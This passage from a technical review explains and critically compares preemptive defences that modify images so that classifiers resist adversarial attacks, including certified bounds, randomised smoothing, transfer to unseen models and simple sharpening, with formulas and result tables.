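Moving the images accounts for most of the improvement. The special training made a large difference only on CIFAR-10 with the L2 budget, where it added nearly six points to the 12 gained by moving the images.

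The ImageNet figures are low partly because the classifier was right on only 56% of images even without an attack. Of the images it classified correctly, 84% withstood AutoAttack after protection at 4/255, compared with 49% before. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the share rose from 60% to 94%.

These classifiers were all somewhat robust before anyone protected an image. The 81.70% figure therefore describes protection added to adversarial training, not protection used alone. The defender can only move an image into a robust region that already exists nearby, and adversarial training creates such regions. This fits the near-zero gains that Wang, Chang and colleagues found on ordinary models.

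The protection also holds better against PGD, the attack used to compute it, than against AutoAttack. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy under PGD was 4.5 points higher than under AutoAttack for unprotected images and 8.7 points higher for protected ones. The gap for protected images was wider still with preemptively robust training. This looks like a mild form of the overfitting seen in immune examples.

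The gap matters most when judging the special training. On ImageNet with the L2 budget, that training raised accuracy on protected images by 6.4 points under PGD but by only 0.3 under AutoAttack. This may be because Moon and colleagues trained the ImageNet classifiers with just two PGD steps to save time, which exposed them only to weak attacks.

Randomised smoothing can also produce a suitable classifier, without adversarial training. Moon and colleagues tested this method, in which the classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. The developer trains the underlying network on images with random noise instead of adversarial examples. A majority vote has no useful gradient, so the defender averages the class probabilities over several noisy copies and attacks that average instead.

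With an L2 budget of 3.0 on ImageNet, protection raised the smoothed classifier's accuracy under PGD with ten restarts from 8.61% to 57.24%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.5, accuracy rose from 53.01% to 89.98%. Moon and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on these classifiers, so the figures may overstate the method's effectiveness. Frosio and Kautz object that earlier preemptive methods are only partially effective and lack certification, though Moon and colleagues report certified accuracy for smoothed classifiers.

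### Whether the defender needs the inner attack

The 20 attack steps in each round account for nearly all the computation. Moon and colleagues do not report what happens if the defender skips them and lowers the loss on the image itself, as in *Unadversarial Examples*.

Wang, Chang and colleagues give a partial answer. They adapted the unadversarial method to whole images and compared it with Moon and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They computed the protection on one adversarially trained classifier and attacked the images on another. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack; without protection, accuracy was 74.0%.

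| Method | 2 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the loss of the image itself | 77.1% | 74.0% |
| Two-level search | 80.5% | 82.2% |

With more rounds, the two-level search improved while the simpler method lost all its gains, probably because a long search without an attacker fits the image too closely to the classifier used for the protection. The difference was small on ImageNet, with 70.1% for the simpler method and 71.6% for the two-level search after 100 rounds.

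In another test, Wang, Chang and colleagues computed the protection with a different classifier and took only one large step. Accuracy under PGD was 86.1% when the step lowered the loss directly and 85.8% when it reversed an attack. The inner attack may therefore matter mainly in long searches. None of these comparisons covers Moon and colleagues' own setting, in which the defender has the target classifier and can't overfit to the wrong one.

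The changes the search makes to an image may also be simpler than the calculation suggests. When Moon and colleagues enlarged both budgets until the changes became visible, they found more vivid colours and crisper outlines. The search emphasised features that people also notice, such as the snow on a mountain or the colour of a fox's fur. Liang and Pun criticise the changes made by such methods as opaque to humans, but they also see stronger textures and contrast in the protected images. This observation helped lead them to try plain sharpening, which needs neither a classifier nor a search.

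## Guarantees that every attack within a budget will fail

An image that resists both PGD and AutoAttack may still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has tried. A certificate rules this out because it is a proof, computed from the network itself, that no change within ε alters the prediction.

Researchers began to look for proofs of robustness because new attacks kept defeating published defences. An early example is *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). It proves, for a small MNIST network with one hidden layer, that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, can push the error above 35%.

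Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and for which it has a certificate at ε. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that accuracy under AutoAttack can never be lower than certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between the two. If 60% of images survive AutoAttack and 50% have certificates, nobody knows whether the 10% that survive without a certificate are safe.

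### Bounding a network's output

Suppose an image consists of two values, a and b, and the classifier chooses the correct class when the score 2a − b + c is positive, where c is a constant. The original image scores 0.2, and the attacker can change each value by up to 0.1. The attacker lowers the score most by decreasing a by 0.1, which reduces the score by 0.2, and increasing b by 0.1, which reduces it by another 0.1. The worst possible score is therefore 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so there is no certificate.

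A defender with the same budget can do the opposite, raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1, which lifts the score to 0.5. The attacker can then lower the score by at most 0.3, leaving at least 0.2, so the new image has a certificate that didn't require running an attack.

A deep network needs the same calculation at every layer. In interval bound propagation (IBP), the defender starts with the lowest and highest value that each input can take, l and u. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gives the bounds after multiplication by a weight matrix W, here without the layer's constant term:

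l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u and u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l

W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. The output is lowest when inputs with positive weights take their lowest values and inputs with negative weights take their highest, as in the example. The defender propagates these ranges through the network to the final scores.

The ranges can be much too wide. Suppose two hidden values both equal a, and the score is the first minus the second, plus 0.1. The score is 0.1 whatever the attacker does. But IBP treats the two values as independent, so it allows the first to fall by 0.1 while the second rises by 0.1, and returns a lower bound of −0.1. A missing certificate therefore does not prove that an attack exists.

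Exact verification is usually impractical. It is NP-complete for ordinary networks, according to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), so no known method is fast in every case. CROWN gets tighter bounds than IBP by expressing them as linear functions of the inputs, so that the two copies of a in the example cancel. CROWN is too slow for large networks, but CROWN-IBP combines the two methods and needs less computation than CROWN.

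### Crafting the change from the bound

Frosio and Kautz use CROWN-IBP bounds to decide how to alter an image. Their method is called A5, for "Adversarial Augmentation Against Adversarial Attacks". For each wrong class j, they compute a margin m_j, the lower bound on the correct class's score minus the upper bound on the score of class j. If every margin is positive, no attack within ε can change the prediction. The defender looks for an image x_p within δ of the original that minimises

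E(x_p) = log( 1 + sum over wrong classes j of e^(−m_j) )

The bounds cover every attack, so E, unlike a loss measured with PGD, is never smaller than the true worst-case loss. If E is below log 2 (about 0.693, the same threshold as in Moon and colleagues' lemma), the sum is below 1, so every margin is positive and the image has a certificate. In the two-value example, if we treat the score as the margin, the defensive change lowers E from 0.744 to 0.598.

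The simplest version of A5 runs this search separately for each image and needs the correct label. Frosio and Kautz use it to study what is possible and see little practical use for it.

In the practical version, a second network called the robustifier produces the protective change in a single pass. For CIFAR-10 it has only three convolutional layers. The developer trains it on labelled images to minimise the average E for a fixed classifier. Once trained, it needs no labels. A manufacturer could put it in a camera's firmware, and the service would keep its existing classifier.

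Developers can also train the robustifier and classifier together. This gives better results, but the service then has to replace its classifier. If the learning rate is too low, the two networks barely improve on their starting point, and if it is too high, training becomes unstable.

### Results on four datasets

The next table gives clean error, then certified error, both in per cent. Certified error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong or cannot certify. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The unprotected results come from classifiers trained with CROWN-IBP.

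| Images | Attacker's budget ε | Defender's budget δ | Unprotected | Robustifier | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.92 / 5.41 | 1.00 / 2.54 | 0.77 / 1.40 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.41 / 9.98 | 1.32 / 1.99 | 0.94 / 1.59 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | 0.3 | 15.11 / 22.92 | 14.27 / 15.75 | 11.41 / 15.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 54.60 / 67.11 | 53.24 / 61.93 | 50.74 / 59.49 |
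| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 32/255 | 54.60 / 67.11 | 51.70 / 57.43 | 41.59 / 45.55 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 16/255 | 75.33 / 84.80 | Not reported | 71.50 / 78.54 |

Protection lowered certified error in every case, but by very different amounts. On MNIST at 0.3, the robustifier removed four-fifths of the certified error. On CIFAR-10 with equal defence and attack budgets, it removed about five percentage points. Frosio and Kautz's headline reductions on CIFAR-10, 19 points in clean error and 24 in certified error, come from joint training with a defence budget of 32/255, four times the attacker's.

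The CIFAR-10 results don't support the expectation that certified bounds give stronger protection than Moon and colleagues' search. With both budgets at 8/255, A5 with joint training had 43% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Moon and colleagues reported 81.70% on protected images. Much of the gap comes from the classifiers, because the one trained for certification misclassified more than half of the images before any attack. A defender who wants a proof currently has to start from a much less accurate classifier.

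A5 also depends heavily on knowing the correct label. On TinyImageNet, the version that knows the label lowered clean error from 75.33% to 18.14% and certified error to 25.08%. Most of that improvement probably comes from encoding the label in the image, since Frosio and Kautz saw patterns specific to each class. Without the label, even joint training lowered clean error by only four percentage points.

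On MNIST at 0.3, though, the search that was given the label had a certified error of 3.40%, compared with 1.99% for the robustifier under the same limit, so the search must have missed better solutions. Frosio and Kautz suspect that obfuscated gradients hamper the image-by-image search.

These methods guarantee nothing if the fixed classifier has had only ordinary training. On MNIST, certified error stayed at 100% for every defence budget, with both the search and the robustifier. Some of those images still survived AutoAttack, so the failure is partly a failure to prove robustness. A classifier trained against attacks that are too small has the same problem, but joint training can fix it. Frosio and Kautz took a classifier trained for ε = 0.1 and attacked it at 0.3. With a defence budget of 0.3, certified error stayed at 100% with the robustifier alone but fell to 1.38% with joint training.

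CROWN-IBP is no longer the best starting point for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes methods based on the Lipschitz constant as the undisputed leaders at that budget. This constant, L, limits how fast a network's scores can change as the image changes. If a developer builds a network with a known L, one ordinary pass gives a certificate. For the L2 norm, Brau and colleagues give its radius as

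r = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

The formula also limits how much a pre-defence can increase the certified radius. Moving an image by δ changes the gap between the top two scores by at most √2 · L · δ, so the radius grows by at most δ. Raising an image's radius from 0.3 to 0.5, for example, requires changing the image by at least 0.2. Frosio and Kautz suggested combining A5 with networks of this kind but did not test the combination.

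### Objects designed to be certifiable

The designer of an object can apply A5 before anyone photographs it. Frosio and Kautz demonstrated this with 62 printed characters for a text-recognition system. They adjusted the character shapes to minimise E, averaged over simulated scans with random rotation, perspective, noise and blur. In one version they also trained the classifier. The attacker could then change each pixel of the scanned image by up to 0.1.

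| Method | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.89% | 100.00% |
| Classifier trained with CROWN-IBP | 3.85% | 13.85% |
| New character shapes | 3.08% | 11.84% |
| New character shapes and classifier trained together | 0.73% | 4.20% |

Changing the shapes alone helped only a little. With joint training, the system made fewer errors than the ordinary classifier even without an attack, although the characters looked only slightly different.

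The guarantee covers changes to the pixels of each simulated scan, but not every angle from which a camera might see a character, because Frosio and Kautz sampled the angles at random. They propose road signs as another use but did not test attacks on the object itself, such as adding a sticker.

### Certificates from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, the method in which a classifier votes over many noisy copies of an image, gives a different kind of certificate. A small change to the image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can shift the vote only slightly. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the certified L2 radius as

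r = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower estimate of the winning class's share of the vote, and p₂ is an upper estimate of the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 97.7% becomes 2. Because the shares are estimated from random samples, the certificate holds only with high probability.

Moon and colleagues calculated certificates for images they had protected with their two-level search, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The L2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet.

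| Images | Noise σ | Clean accuracy, unprotected | Clean accuracy, protected | Certified accuracy, unprotected | Certified accuracy, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 82.84% | 84.72% | 55.58% | 77.95% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 47.02% | 52.66% | 12.68% | 27.89% |

These gains are large, especially as the search never used the certificate, whereas A5 improves the certified bound directly.

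The low ImageNet figures follow from the formula. If the top two classes share all the votes, the top class needs 97.7% of them to certify a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and nearly 99.9% to certify a radius of 3.0 with σ = 1.0. Less noise would not allow the larger radius, because with σ = 0.25 even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies would certify a radius of only about 0.95 at 99.9% confidence. Stronger noise lowers accuracy, however. In Moon and colleagues' PGD tests on ImageNet with σ = 0.25, clean accuracy on unprotected images was 69.93%.

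A service that uses fewer copies gets a weaker assurance. Moon and colleagues used 50 copies for an ordinary prediction. At the edge of the certified radius, the correct class may lead only narrowly in the full vote, so a sample of 50 can pick the wrong class.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. In one of Frosio and Kautz's failed experiments, joint training that began with an ordinary MNIST classifier ended with clean, AutoAttack and certified errors all at 88.66%. The network was probably calling every digit a 1, which is right about 11% of the time, so no attack could change its predictions.

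Cullen and colleagues point out that an already attacked image can also have a certificate. If an image already misleads the classifier, a robustifier could make the wrong prediction harder to change. Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

Each certificate applies to one budget under one norm. An L-infinity certificate at 8/255 gives no protection against an attacker who changes a single colour value by half its range, or who rotates the image slightly. Wang, Chang and colleagues note that certified defences typically cover L-infinity budgets of no more than 8/255, which a real attacker may exceed.

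The distance is also measured from the protected image, so a certificate does not stop an attacker who has the original. A wider certificate cannot solve this. If the defender moved the image by δ, covering every attack within ε of the original would require a radius of up to ε + δ around the protected image. But if such a certificate existed, every image within ε of the original would already have the same class, and the original would have needed no protection.

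Finally, a certificate applies to only one set of weights. It no longer holds once the service updates its model, and it doesn't cover anyone else's. Frosio and Kautz say they do not know whether their protected images also help other classifiers. Wang, Chang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained model that had not been used to create A5's protection, setting both budgets to 8/255. With A5, accuracy under AutoAttack went from 74.0% to 73.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.9% to 93.3%.

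Wang, Chang and colleagues attribute the result to the small defence budget. The budget can be only part of the reason, because the robustifier lowered AutoAttack error on its own classifier from 66.34% to 61.38% at the same budget. The change of model is the more likely cause.

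## Protecting an image for models the defender has never seen

The owner of a photograph rarely knows which model will process it. A shop's search engine, a social network's tagger and a moderation filter may all process the same file, and each company may later replace its model. A5's certificates hold for one set of weights, and its protection gave no benefit on another classifier. Protection for unknown models has to rely on something those models have in common.

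### What different models share

Zhang, Chen and colleagues regard networks' sensitivity to tiny perturbations as structural. Networks rely on faint statistical patterns in images that people ignore, and a decade of new architectures has not changed this. The methods in this section rest on the shared-weakness hypothesis, which holds that many models depend on the same patterns. If so, an attacker can weaken those patterns without knowing the target model, and a defender can strengthen them in advance.

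The main evidence that an image can be protected for unseen models is that attacks transfer between models. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks across 181 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Some models had published defences, such as adversarial training, and the others had none. Attacks transferred best when the attacker's surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended.

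Against undefended CIFAR-10 targets, attacks computed on undefended surrogates lowered accuracy by 49 points more than attacks computed on the most effective defended surrogate. Against defended targets, attacks computed on even the least effective defended surrogate lowered accuracy by 4.6 points more than those computed on undefended surrogates. On ImageNet, these gaps were 25 and 1.7 points. Defended and undefended models therefore seem to share weaknesses mostly within their own group.

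*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found instead that attacks computed on adversarially trained models transfer significantly better than those computed on ordinary ones. Its benchmark used the MIG attack with a budget of 16/255, at least twice what Fenaux and colleagues used, which may explain part of the disagreement. The results conflict only for ordinary targets, and both support using a robust surrogate when the target is also robust.

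Protection is harder to transfer than an attack. Suppose the target has a single straight decision boundary at distance d from the image, and the attacker and the defender each have an L2 budget of ε. A defender who knew the target would move the image directly away from the boundary. A defender with only a surrogate moves it at an angle θ to that direction, so the distance grows by ε · cos θ instead of ε. If the attacker knows the target and heads straight for the boundary, the protection holds when

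d + ε · cos θ > ε, which means cos θ > 1 − d/ε

An image 0.8ε from the boundary needs a cosine above 0.2, but an image 0.1ε away needs one above 0.9. Adversarial training keeps many images well away from the boundary, while ordinary training leaves most very close to it. A loosely matched surrogate can therefore protect many images on an adversarially trained model and hardly any on an ordinary one.

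The condition is easier to meet when the attacker also has to use a surrogate. If the attack moves the image at an angle φ to the shortest path to the boundary, the protection holds when d > ε · (cos φ − cos θ). If cos φ is 0.3 and cos θ is 0.2, every image more than 0.1ε from the boundary is safe. The attacker knows the target model in the main tests of Wang, Chang and colleagues but not in Liang and Pun's work, so their results are not directly comparable.

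### One model for the label, another for the gradients

*Towards Efficient Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Fast Preemption, renamed Minimal Sufficient Preemptive Defense in the 2026 revision. The method uses two models, neither of which has to be the target. One predicts the image's class, ŷ, and the other is a surrogate that supplies the gradients.

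Moon and colleagues used one classifier both to label the image and to supply the gradients. That forces a compromise, because the gradients should come from an adversarially trained network, and such networks make more mistakes on clean images. A separate labelling model can be an ordinary network chosen only for accuracy, because it labels the photograph before any attacker has access to it.

In 2024, Wang, Chang and colleagues measured the effect of the labels on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They changed only the labels, keeping Moon and colleagues' surrogate and 100-round search. The target was RaWideResNet-70-16, an adversarially trained network not used to protect the images. Both budgets were 8/255.

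| Source of the labels | Accuracy of the labels | Target's clean accuracy | Target's accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | None used | 93.5% | 71.4% |
| Moon and colleagues' classifier | 89.1% | 91.9% | 81.0% |
| An ordinary ResNeXt network | 95.9% | 95.4% | 82.7% |
| True labels | 100% | 97.2% | 83.1% |

The target's clean accuracy follows the accuracy of the labels, because the protection carries the labelling model's mistakes over to the target. If an owner's labelling model is less accurate than the service's classifier, protection could make the service's predictions on unattacked photographs slightly worse.

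The choice of surrogate matters more. Using the ResNeXt labels and a different target, XCiT-L12, Wang, Chang and colleagues compared three adversarially trained surrogates.

| Surrogate | Its own accuracy under AutoAttack | Target's accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues' classifier | 42.4% | 70.8% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 58.6% | 77.3% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.4% | 76.2% |

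Replacing the least robust surrogate raised the target's accuracy by more than five points. Greater robustness beyond that brought no gain, although the last two rows differ by only 11 images. They chose PreActResNet-18, which is also the smallest and fastest of the three, and left a better way of choosing surrogates to future work.

### Forward and backward steps

The search for the protective change uses two kinds of step. A forward step follows the surrogate's gradient towards a lower loss. Starting from z⁰ = x, the current version of the image, it takes K small inner steps:

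z^(k+1) = z^(k) − α · sign(∇L(z^(k), ŷ))

It then moves the image part of the way to the end of this path:

x ← x + η · (z^K − x)

The fraction η is the learning rate. A backward step does the reverse. It first computes an attack on the surrogate, using PGD with K steps:

z^(k+1) = z^(k) + α · sign(∇L(z^(k), ŷ))

It then moves the image in the direction opposite to the attack:

x ← x − η · (z^K − x)

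After either kind of step, the defender clips the image to within δ of the original. Wang, Chang and colleagues describe Moon and colleagues' search as using only backward steps, while the unadversarial method uses forward steps.

Both kinds of step subtract a sum of gradient signs from the image. They differ only in where they measure the gradients. A forward step measures them at points that the surrogate classifies with growing confidence, and a backward step measures them at points where the surrogate is increasingly likely to be wrong. If K is 1, both measure a single gradient at the starting point, so they make the same change.

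The 2024 version replaces PGD with FGSM, so each path has only one inner step. To make up for the cruder attack, the defender adds different random noise to each of 20 copies of the image, computes an FGSM step for each copy and averages the results. The graphics processor handles all 20 copies at once, which takes much less time than running 20 steps in sequence.

If n is the noise added to one copy and s is the gradient signs measured there, the forward change from that copy is n − δ · s, and the reversed attack in a backward step is −n − δ · s. The noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it nearly cancels out in the average, and the two kinds of step are almost the same until clipping takes effect.

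Clipping makes a difference from the second step on. Suppose the limit is 8, the first step has lowered a colour value by 5, and the gradient still favours lowering it. Ignoring the noise, a forward path can go down by only 3 more before it reaches the limit, so with a learning rate of 0.7 the value falls by 2.1. The attack in a backward step raises the value by 8, which keeps it within the upper limit. Reversing that change with the same learning rate would lower the value by 5.6, but the limit stops it after 3. In a search of two or three steps, backward steps may therefore help partly because they make larger changes.

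The 2024 method takes one forward step followed by two backward ones. On RaWideResNet-70-16, accuracy under AutoAttack was 85.9% with this method, compared with 82.7% for 100 backward steps with the same labels and Moon and colleagues' surrogate. Averaging over 20 noisy copies contributed little, since accuracy with one copy was still 85.4%, a difference of five images in 1,000. Wang, Chang and colleagues describe performance without averaging as poor, but their own figures do not support this.

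### Why reversed attacks might transfer better

The difference between the two kinds of step matters in longer searches, where the inner paths have many steps. After 100 rounds, lowering the loss directly no longer helped on an unseen model, while reversed attacks still did. Wang, Chang and colleagues also found that many backward steps in a row could undo some of the overfitting caused by a few forward steps.

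They explain this as the difference between "being right" and "not being wrong". A forward path raises the surrogate's score for one class, so the gradients along it all point in nearly the same direction, which may be a direction that works only for that surrogate. An attack path passes through places where several wrong classes compete, so its gradients point in more varied directions. Reversing the attack spreads the change over many directions, some of which should also affect other models.

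The 2026 revision tries to prove this in two stages. It first claims that if the gradients of the surrogate and target are positively aligned, the two models share a "vulnerable subspace", and protection computed along it transfers. It then claims that backward steps put more of their change into this subspace than forward steps do.

In the proof, the subspace is a single direction, the target's own gradient. The first claim is therefore just that a small step against one model's gradient lowers the other model's loss if the two gradients point partly the same way. This is true, but it follows directly from the assumption that the gradients are aligned.

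The proof also makes transfer look more fragile than it is. If r is an attack that follows the surrogate's gradient, and g is the target's gradient, reversing r changes the target's loss by approximately

−‖r‖ · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Wang, Chang and colleagues have cos² θ here. They first keep only the part of r that lies along g, which already brings in one factor of cos θ, and then multiply by cos θ again, although that part is at no angle to g. For example, let g = (1, 0) and r = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and the cosine is 0.6. Subtracting r from the image lowers the first value by 0.6, so the loss falls by 0.6, while their formula gives 0.36. With a cosine of 0.2, the correct formula gives a fifth of the full effect and theirs only a twenty-fifth.

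The second claim is true only if the separate parts of the backward change align well enough with the shared direction. Suppose the forward and backward changes both have length 1, and the forward change has a cosine of 0.5 with the shared direction, so it moves the image 0.5 along that direction. If the backward change has four perpendicular parts, each with length 0.5 and a cosine of 0.2, it moves the image only 4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 along the shared direction. With cosines of 0.3, it moves the image 0.6. Parts whose cosines have opposite signs would partly cancel. Wang, Chang and colleagues assume sufficient alignment, so the evidence that backward steps transfer better comes from their experiments.

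A simpler explanation may be enough, namely that an attack path collects gradients from a wider area around the image, and averaging them removes irregularities specific to one surrogate. Variance tuning, which averages gradients similarly, was the most effective way to make immune examples resist unfamiliar attacks.

### Robust and ordinary surrogates

Wang, Chang and colleagues measured how well the gradients of different models agree. The gradients of adversarially trained surrogates had consistently positive cosine similarity with those of other architectures. For ordinary surrogates, the similarity was close to zero and the protection was useless. The shared-weakness hypothesis predicts this pattern, which explains why the surrogate has to be a robust model.

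They report that such surrogates led to 0% accuracy under strong attacks. The target in those tests was probably an ordinary model too, because even if the protection did nothing, a robust target's accuracy would stay near its unprotected level, which is far above zero.

But alignment can't be the whole explanation, because protection computed from an ordinary target's own gradients hardly helped, even though the cosine is then 1. The target also needs robust points close to the image.

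Ordinary models can share weaknesses even when their gradient similarity is near zero. Fenaux and colleagues found that attacks transfer very well between them. An ordinary network's boundaries are so close to most images that an attack can succeed even if low similarity means that only a small part of it affects the target. An equally small effect gives a defender little protection, since the attacker can still use the whole budget.

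### Results on unseen models

The broadest test in the 2026 revision covers ten CIFAR-10 models. The attacker uses AutoAttack with full knowledge of each model but does not know about the protection.

| Defence | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0% |
| DiffPure, a diffusion purifier | 71.7% |
| Moon and colleagues' search | 73.1% |
| Minimal Sufficient Preemptive Defense | 78.3% |

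The new method removed 44% of the errors made under attack, and Moon and colleagues' search removed 31%. The ten models averaged 61.0% without protection, which implies that most were already robust, because ordinary models score close to zero. These averages are therefore evidence that protection transfers between robust models, but they are little evidence about other models. The purifier's figure may be too high, since stronger attacks have greatly reduced the measured robustness of diffusion purifiers.

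Part of the lead over Moon and colleagues comes from the choice of surrogate model. Their method was designed for a defender who has the target classifier, and the 2024 comparison ran it with their own classifier, the weakest of the three surrogates. When Wang, Chang and colleagues changed only the surrogate in a 100-step backward search, accuracy on XCiT-L12 rose by 6.5 points, more than the 5.2-point lead in the ten-model average. These figures are not directly comparable because they cover different sets of targets, but an owner who runs Moon and colleagues' search with a well-chosen surrogate could probably eliminate much of the lead.

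The 2024 version also reports that the new method raised clean accuracy on RaWideResNet-70-16 from 93.3% to 95.3%, whereas Moon and colleagues' method lowered it to 92.0% and DiffPure lowered it to 91.4%. The new method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 72.8% to 85.6%.

For their ImageNet tests, Wang, Chang and colleagues used 1,000 images selected for a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. These are easier to classify than typical ImageNet photographs, so the accuracies are much higher than in Moon and colleagues' tests. The target was an adversarially trained Swin-L, and the surrogate was a robust ConvNeXt-L. The defender's L-infinity budget was 4/255 throughout. The last two columns give accuracy under AutoAttack.

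| Defence | Clean accuracy | L-infinity attack, 4/255 | L2 attack, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 67.0% | 59.5% |
| DiffPure | 88.8% | 73.7% | 79.4% |
| Moon and colleagues' search | 93.6% | 71.5% | 62.8% |
| Fast Preemption | 95.1% | 77.1% | 67.4% |
| Fast Preemption and DiffPure | 93.3% | 82.9% | 87.6% |

Protection raised accuracy by ten points under the L-infinity attack and eight under the L2 attack. Under the L2 attack, though, the purifier alone was 12 points better than Fast Preemption. Combining the two methods worked best under both attacks, and clean accuracy was close to that of the unprotected model because the protection made up for the accuracy that purification loses.

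### Sharpening without a surrogate

*Efficient Preemptive Robustification with Image Sharpening* (Liang and Pun, 2026) describes a method that works without a surrogate or any other neural network. The method, which a later version calls Fast Preemptive Robustification, sharpens the image with one small filter. This is useful because owners of some kinds of image, such as medical scans, may not have access to a well-trained model.

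The filter K is a 3×3 grid with 8 in the centre and −1 in the other eight positions. At each pixel, it multiplies the colour value by 8 and subtracts the values of the eight neighbours. The result is a map of fine detail, which the defender adds to the original with a strength β:

x_p = x_o + β · (K ∗ x_o)

The symbol ∗ means the filter passes over every pixel. In an area of uniform colour, the filter gives zero and nothing changes. At a vertical edge with colour values of 100 on the left and 120 on the right, a pixel just to the right of the edge has five neighbours at 120 and three at 100, so the filter gives 8 × 120 − 5 × 120 − 3 × 100 = 60. With β = 0.25, the highest strength in the March 2026 version, that pixel rises to 135. The pixel on the other side of the edge falls to 85, so the step grows from 20 to 50.

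These two pixels each change by 15/255, almost twice the 8/255 that most pre-defences allow. Liang and Pun limit how visible the change is rather than the largest change to any colour value, so their budget is not directly comparable with an L-infinity limit. They describe the sharpening as nearly imperceptible.

They got the idea partly from noticing stronger textures in images protected by other methods. An earlier study of theirs had also found that images with stronger texture are harder to attack. Their explanation is that networks rely heavily on texture, so strengthening it moves the image away from the decision boundaries of many models at once.

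### How fine detail lines up with attacks

The later version tests this idea by comparing the map of fine detail with an average of attack perturbations. The cosine similarity is about 0.2 to 0.3 in magnitude. It is negative between what sharpening adds to the image and what the attacker adds, which is how Liang and Pun describe it in their abstract, so attacks on average partly remove fine detail. Comparing the detail with the reversed attack gives the same magnitude with a positive sign.

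Sharpening is thus roughly a backward step that needs no surrogate model. Wang, Chang and colleagues compute an attack and subtract it from the image, while Liang and Pun add a pattern that points partly opposite to attacks in general.

A cosine of 0.2 is far higher than chance would typically produce. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, and two random patterns of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.003. Image detail and attack perturbations aren't random, so this comparison exaggerates how unusual the result is. The square of the cosine gives the share of the average attack's squared length that lies along the detail this filter picks out, which is only 4% to 9%.

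Under the straight-boundary condition, if the overlap between the sharpening direction and the direction directly away from the target's boundary had a cosine of 0.2, only images that started at least 0.8ε from that boundary would withstand an attacker who knew the target. Many more would withstand a transferred attack, because much of its perturbation would be in directions that do not affect the target. This is only a rough guide, since the average attack may not line up with the shortest path to any one model's boundary.

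### Results for sharpened images

In the later version, sharpening lowered the success rate of untargeted transferred attacks by an average of 12.7 percentage points, and that of targeted attacks from 10.7% to 4.1%. The success rate of attacks computed on several surrogates at once fell by 14.7 points. Attackers combine surrogates to find perturbations that exploit weaknesses common to many models, so this drop suggests that sharpening does more than disturb the quirks of a single surrogate.

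In one example from the March version, the attacker computed an attack called MA on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 10/255 and sent the images to 17 other models. Sharpening at a strength of 0.15 raised the models' average accuracy from 41.3% to 56.0%. Wang, Chang and colleagues found almost no benefit for ordinary models like these, but the results are compatible because the attacker in that study used the target's own gradients rather than another model's.

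Sharpening slightly lowered accuracy on unattacked images. The mean across 18 models fell from 95.0% to 94.5% at a strength of 0.15 and to 93.4% at the highest strength. At the highest strength, DenseNet-161 lost 4.0 points, RegNet-X lost 3.7 and ResNet-50 lost 3.3, while three networks, including Swin-B and the ViT-B/8 vision transformer, gained about half a point. These losses are hard to explain if sharpening moves images away from the boundaries of all models. Liang and Pun suggest that heavily sharpened images no longer resemble the photographs the networks learned from.

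They also tried sharpening on two other tasks. In semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a street scene, it raised the average score under one attack from 35.9 to 37.8 out of 100. In object detection, the score rose from 21.5 to 26.0. They attribute the modest size of these gains to the attacks already transferring poorly between models, which leaves less for sharpening to prevent.

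On adversarially trained models, sharpening lowered the success rate only from 12.1% to 10.3%. In the March version, Liang and Pun computed the attacks for this test on two undefended surrogates, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which may partly explain the low starting rate. Fenaux and colleagues found that benchmarks using only undefended surrogates can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.7. An attacker with a robust surrogate would probably succeed more often, and it is unclear how much sharpening would then help.

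The later version tested only transferred attacks. The March version also tested attacks computed on the target itself and found that sharpening helped most when the attacker's budget was small. Neither version tested an adaptive attacker.

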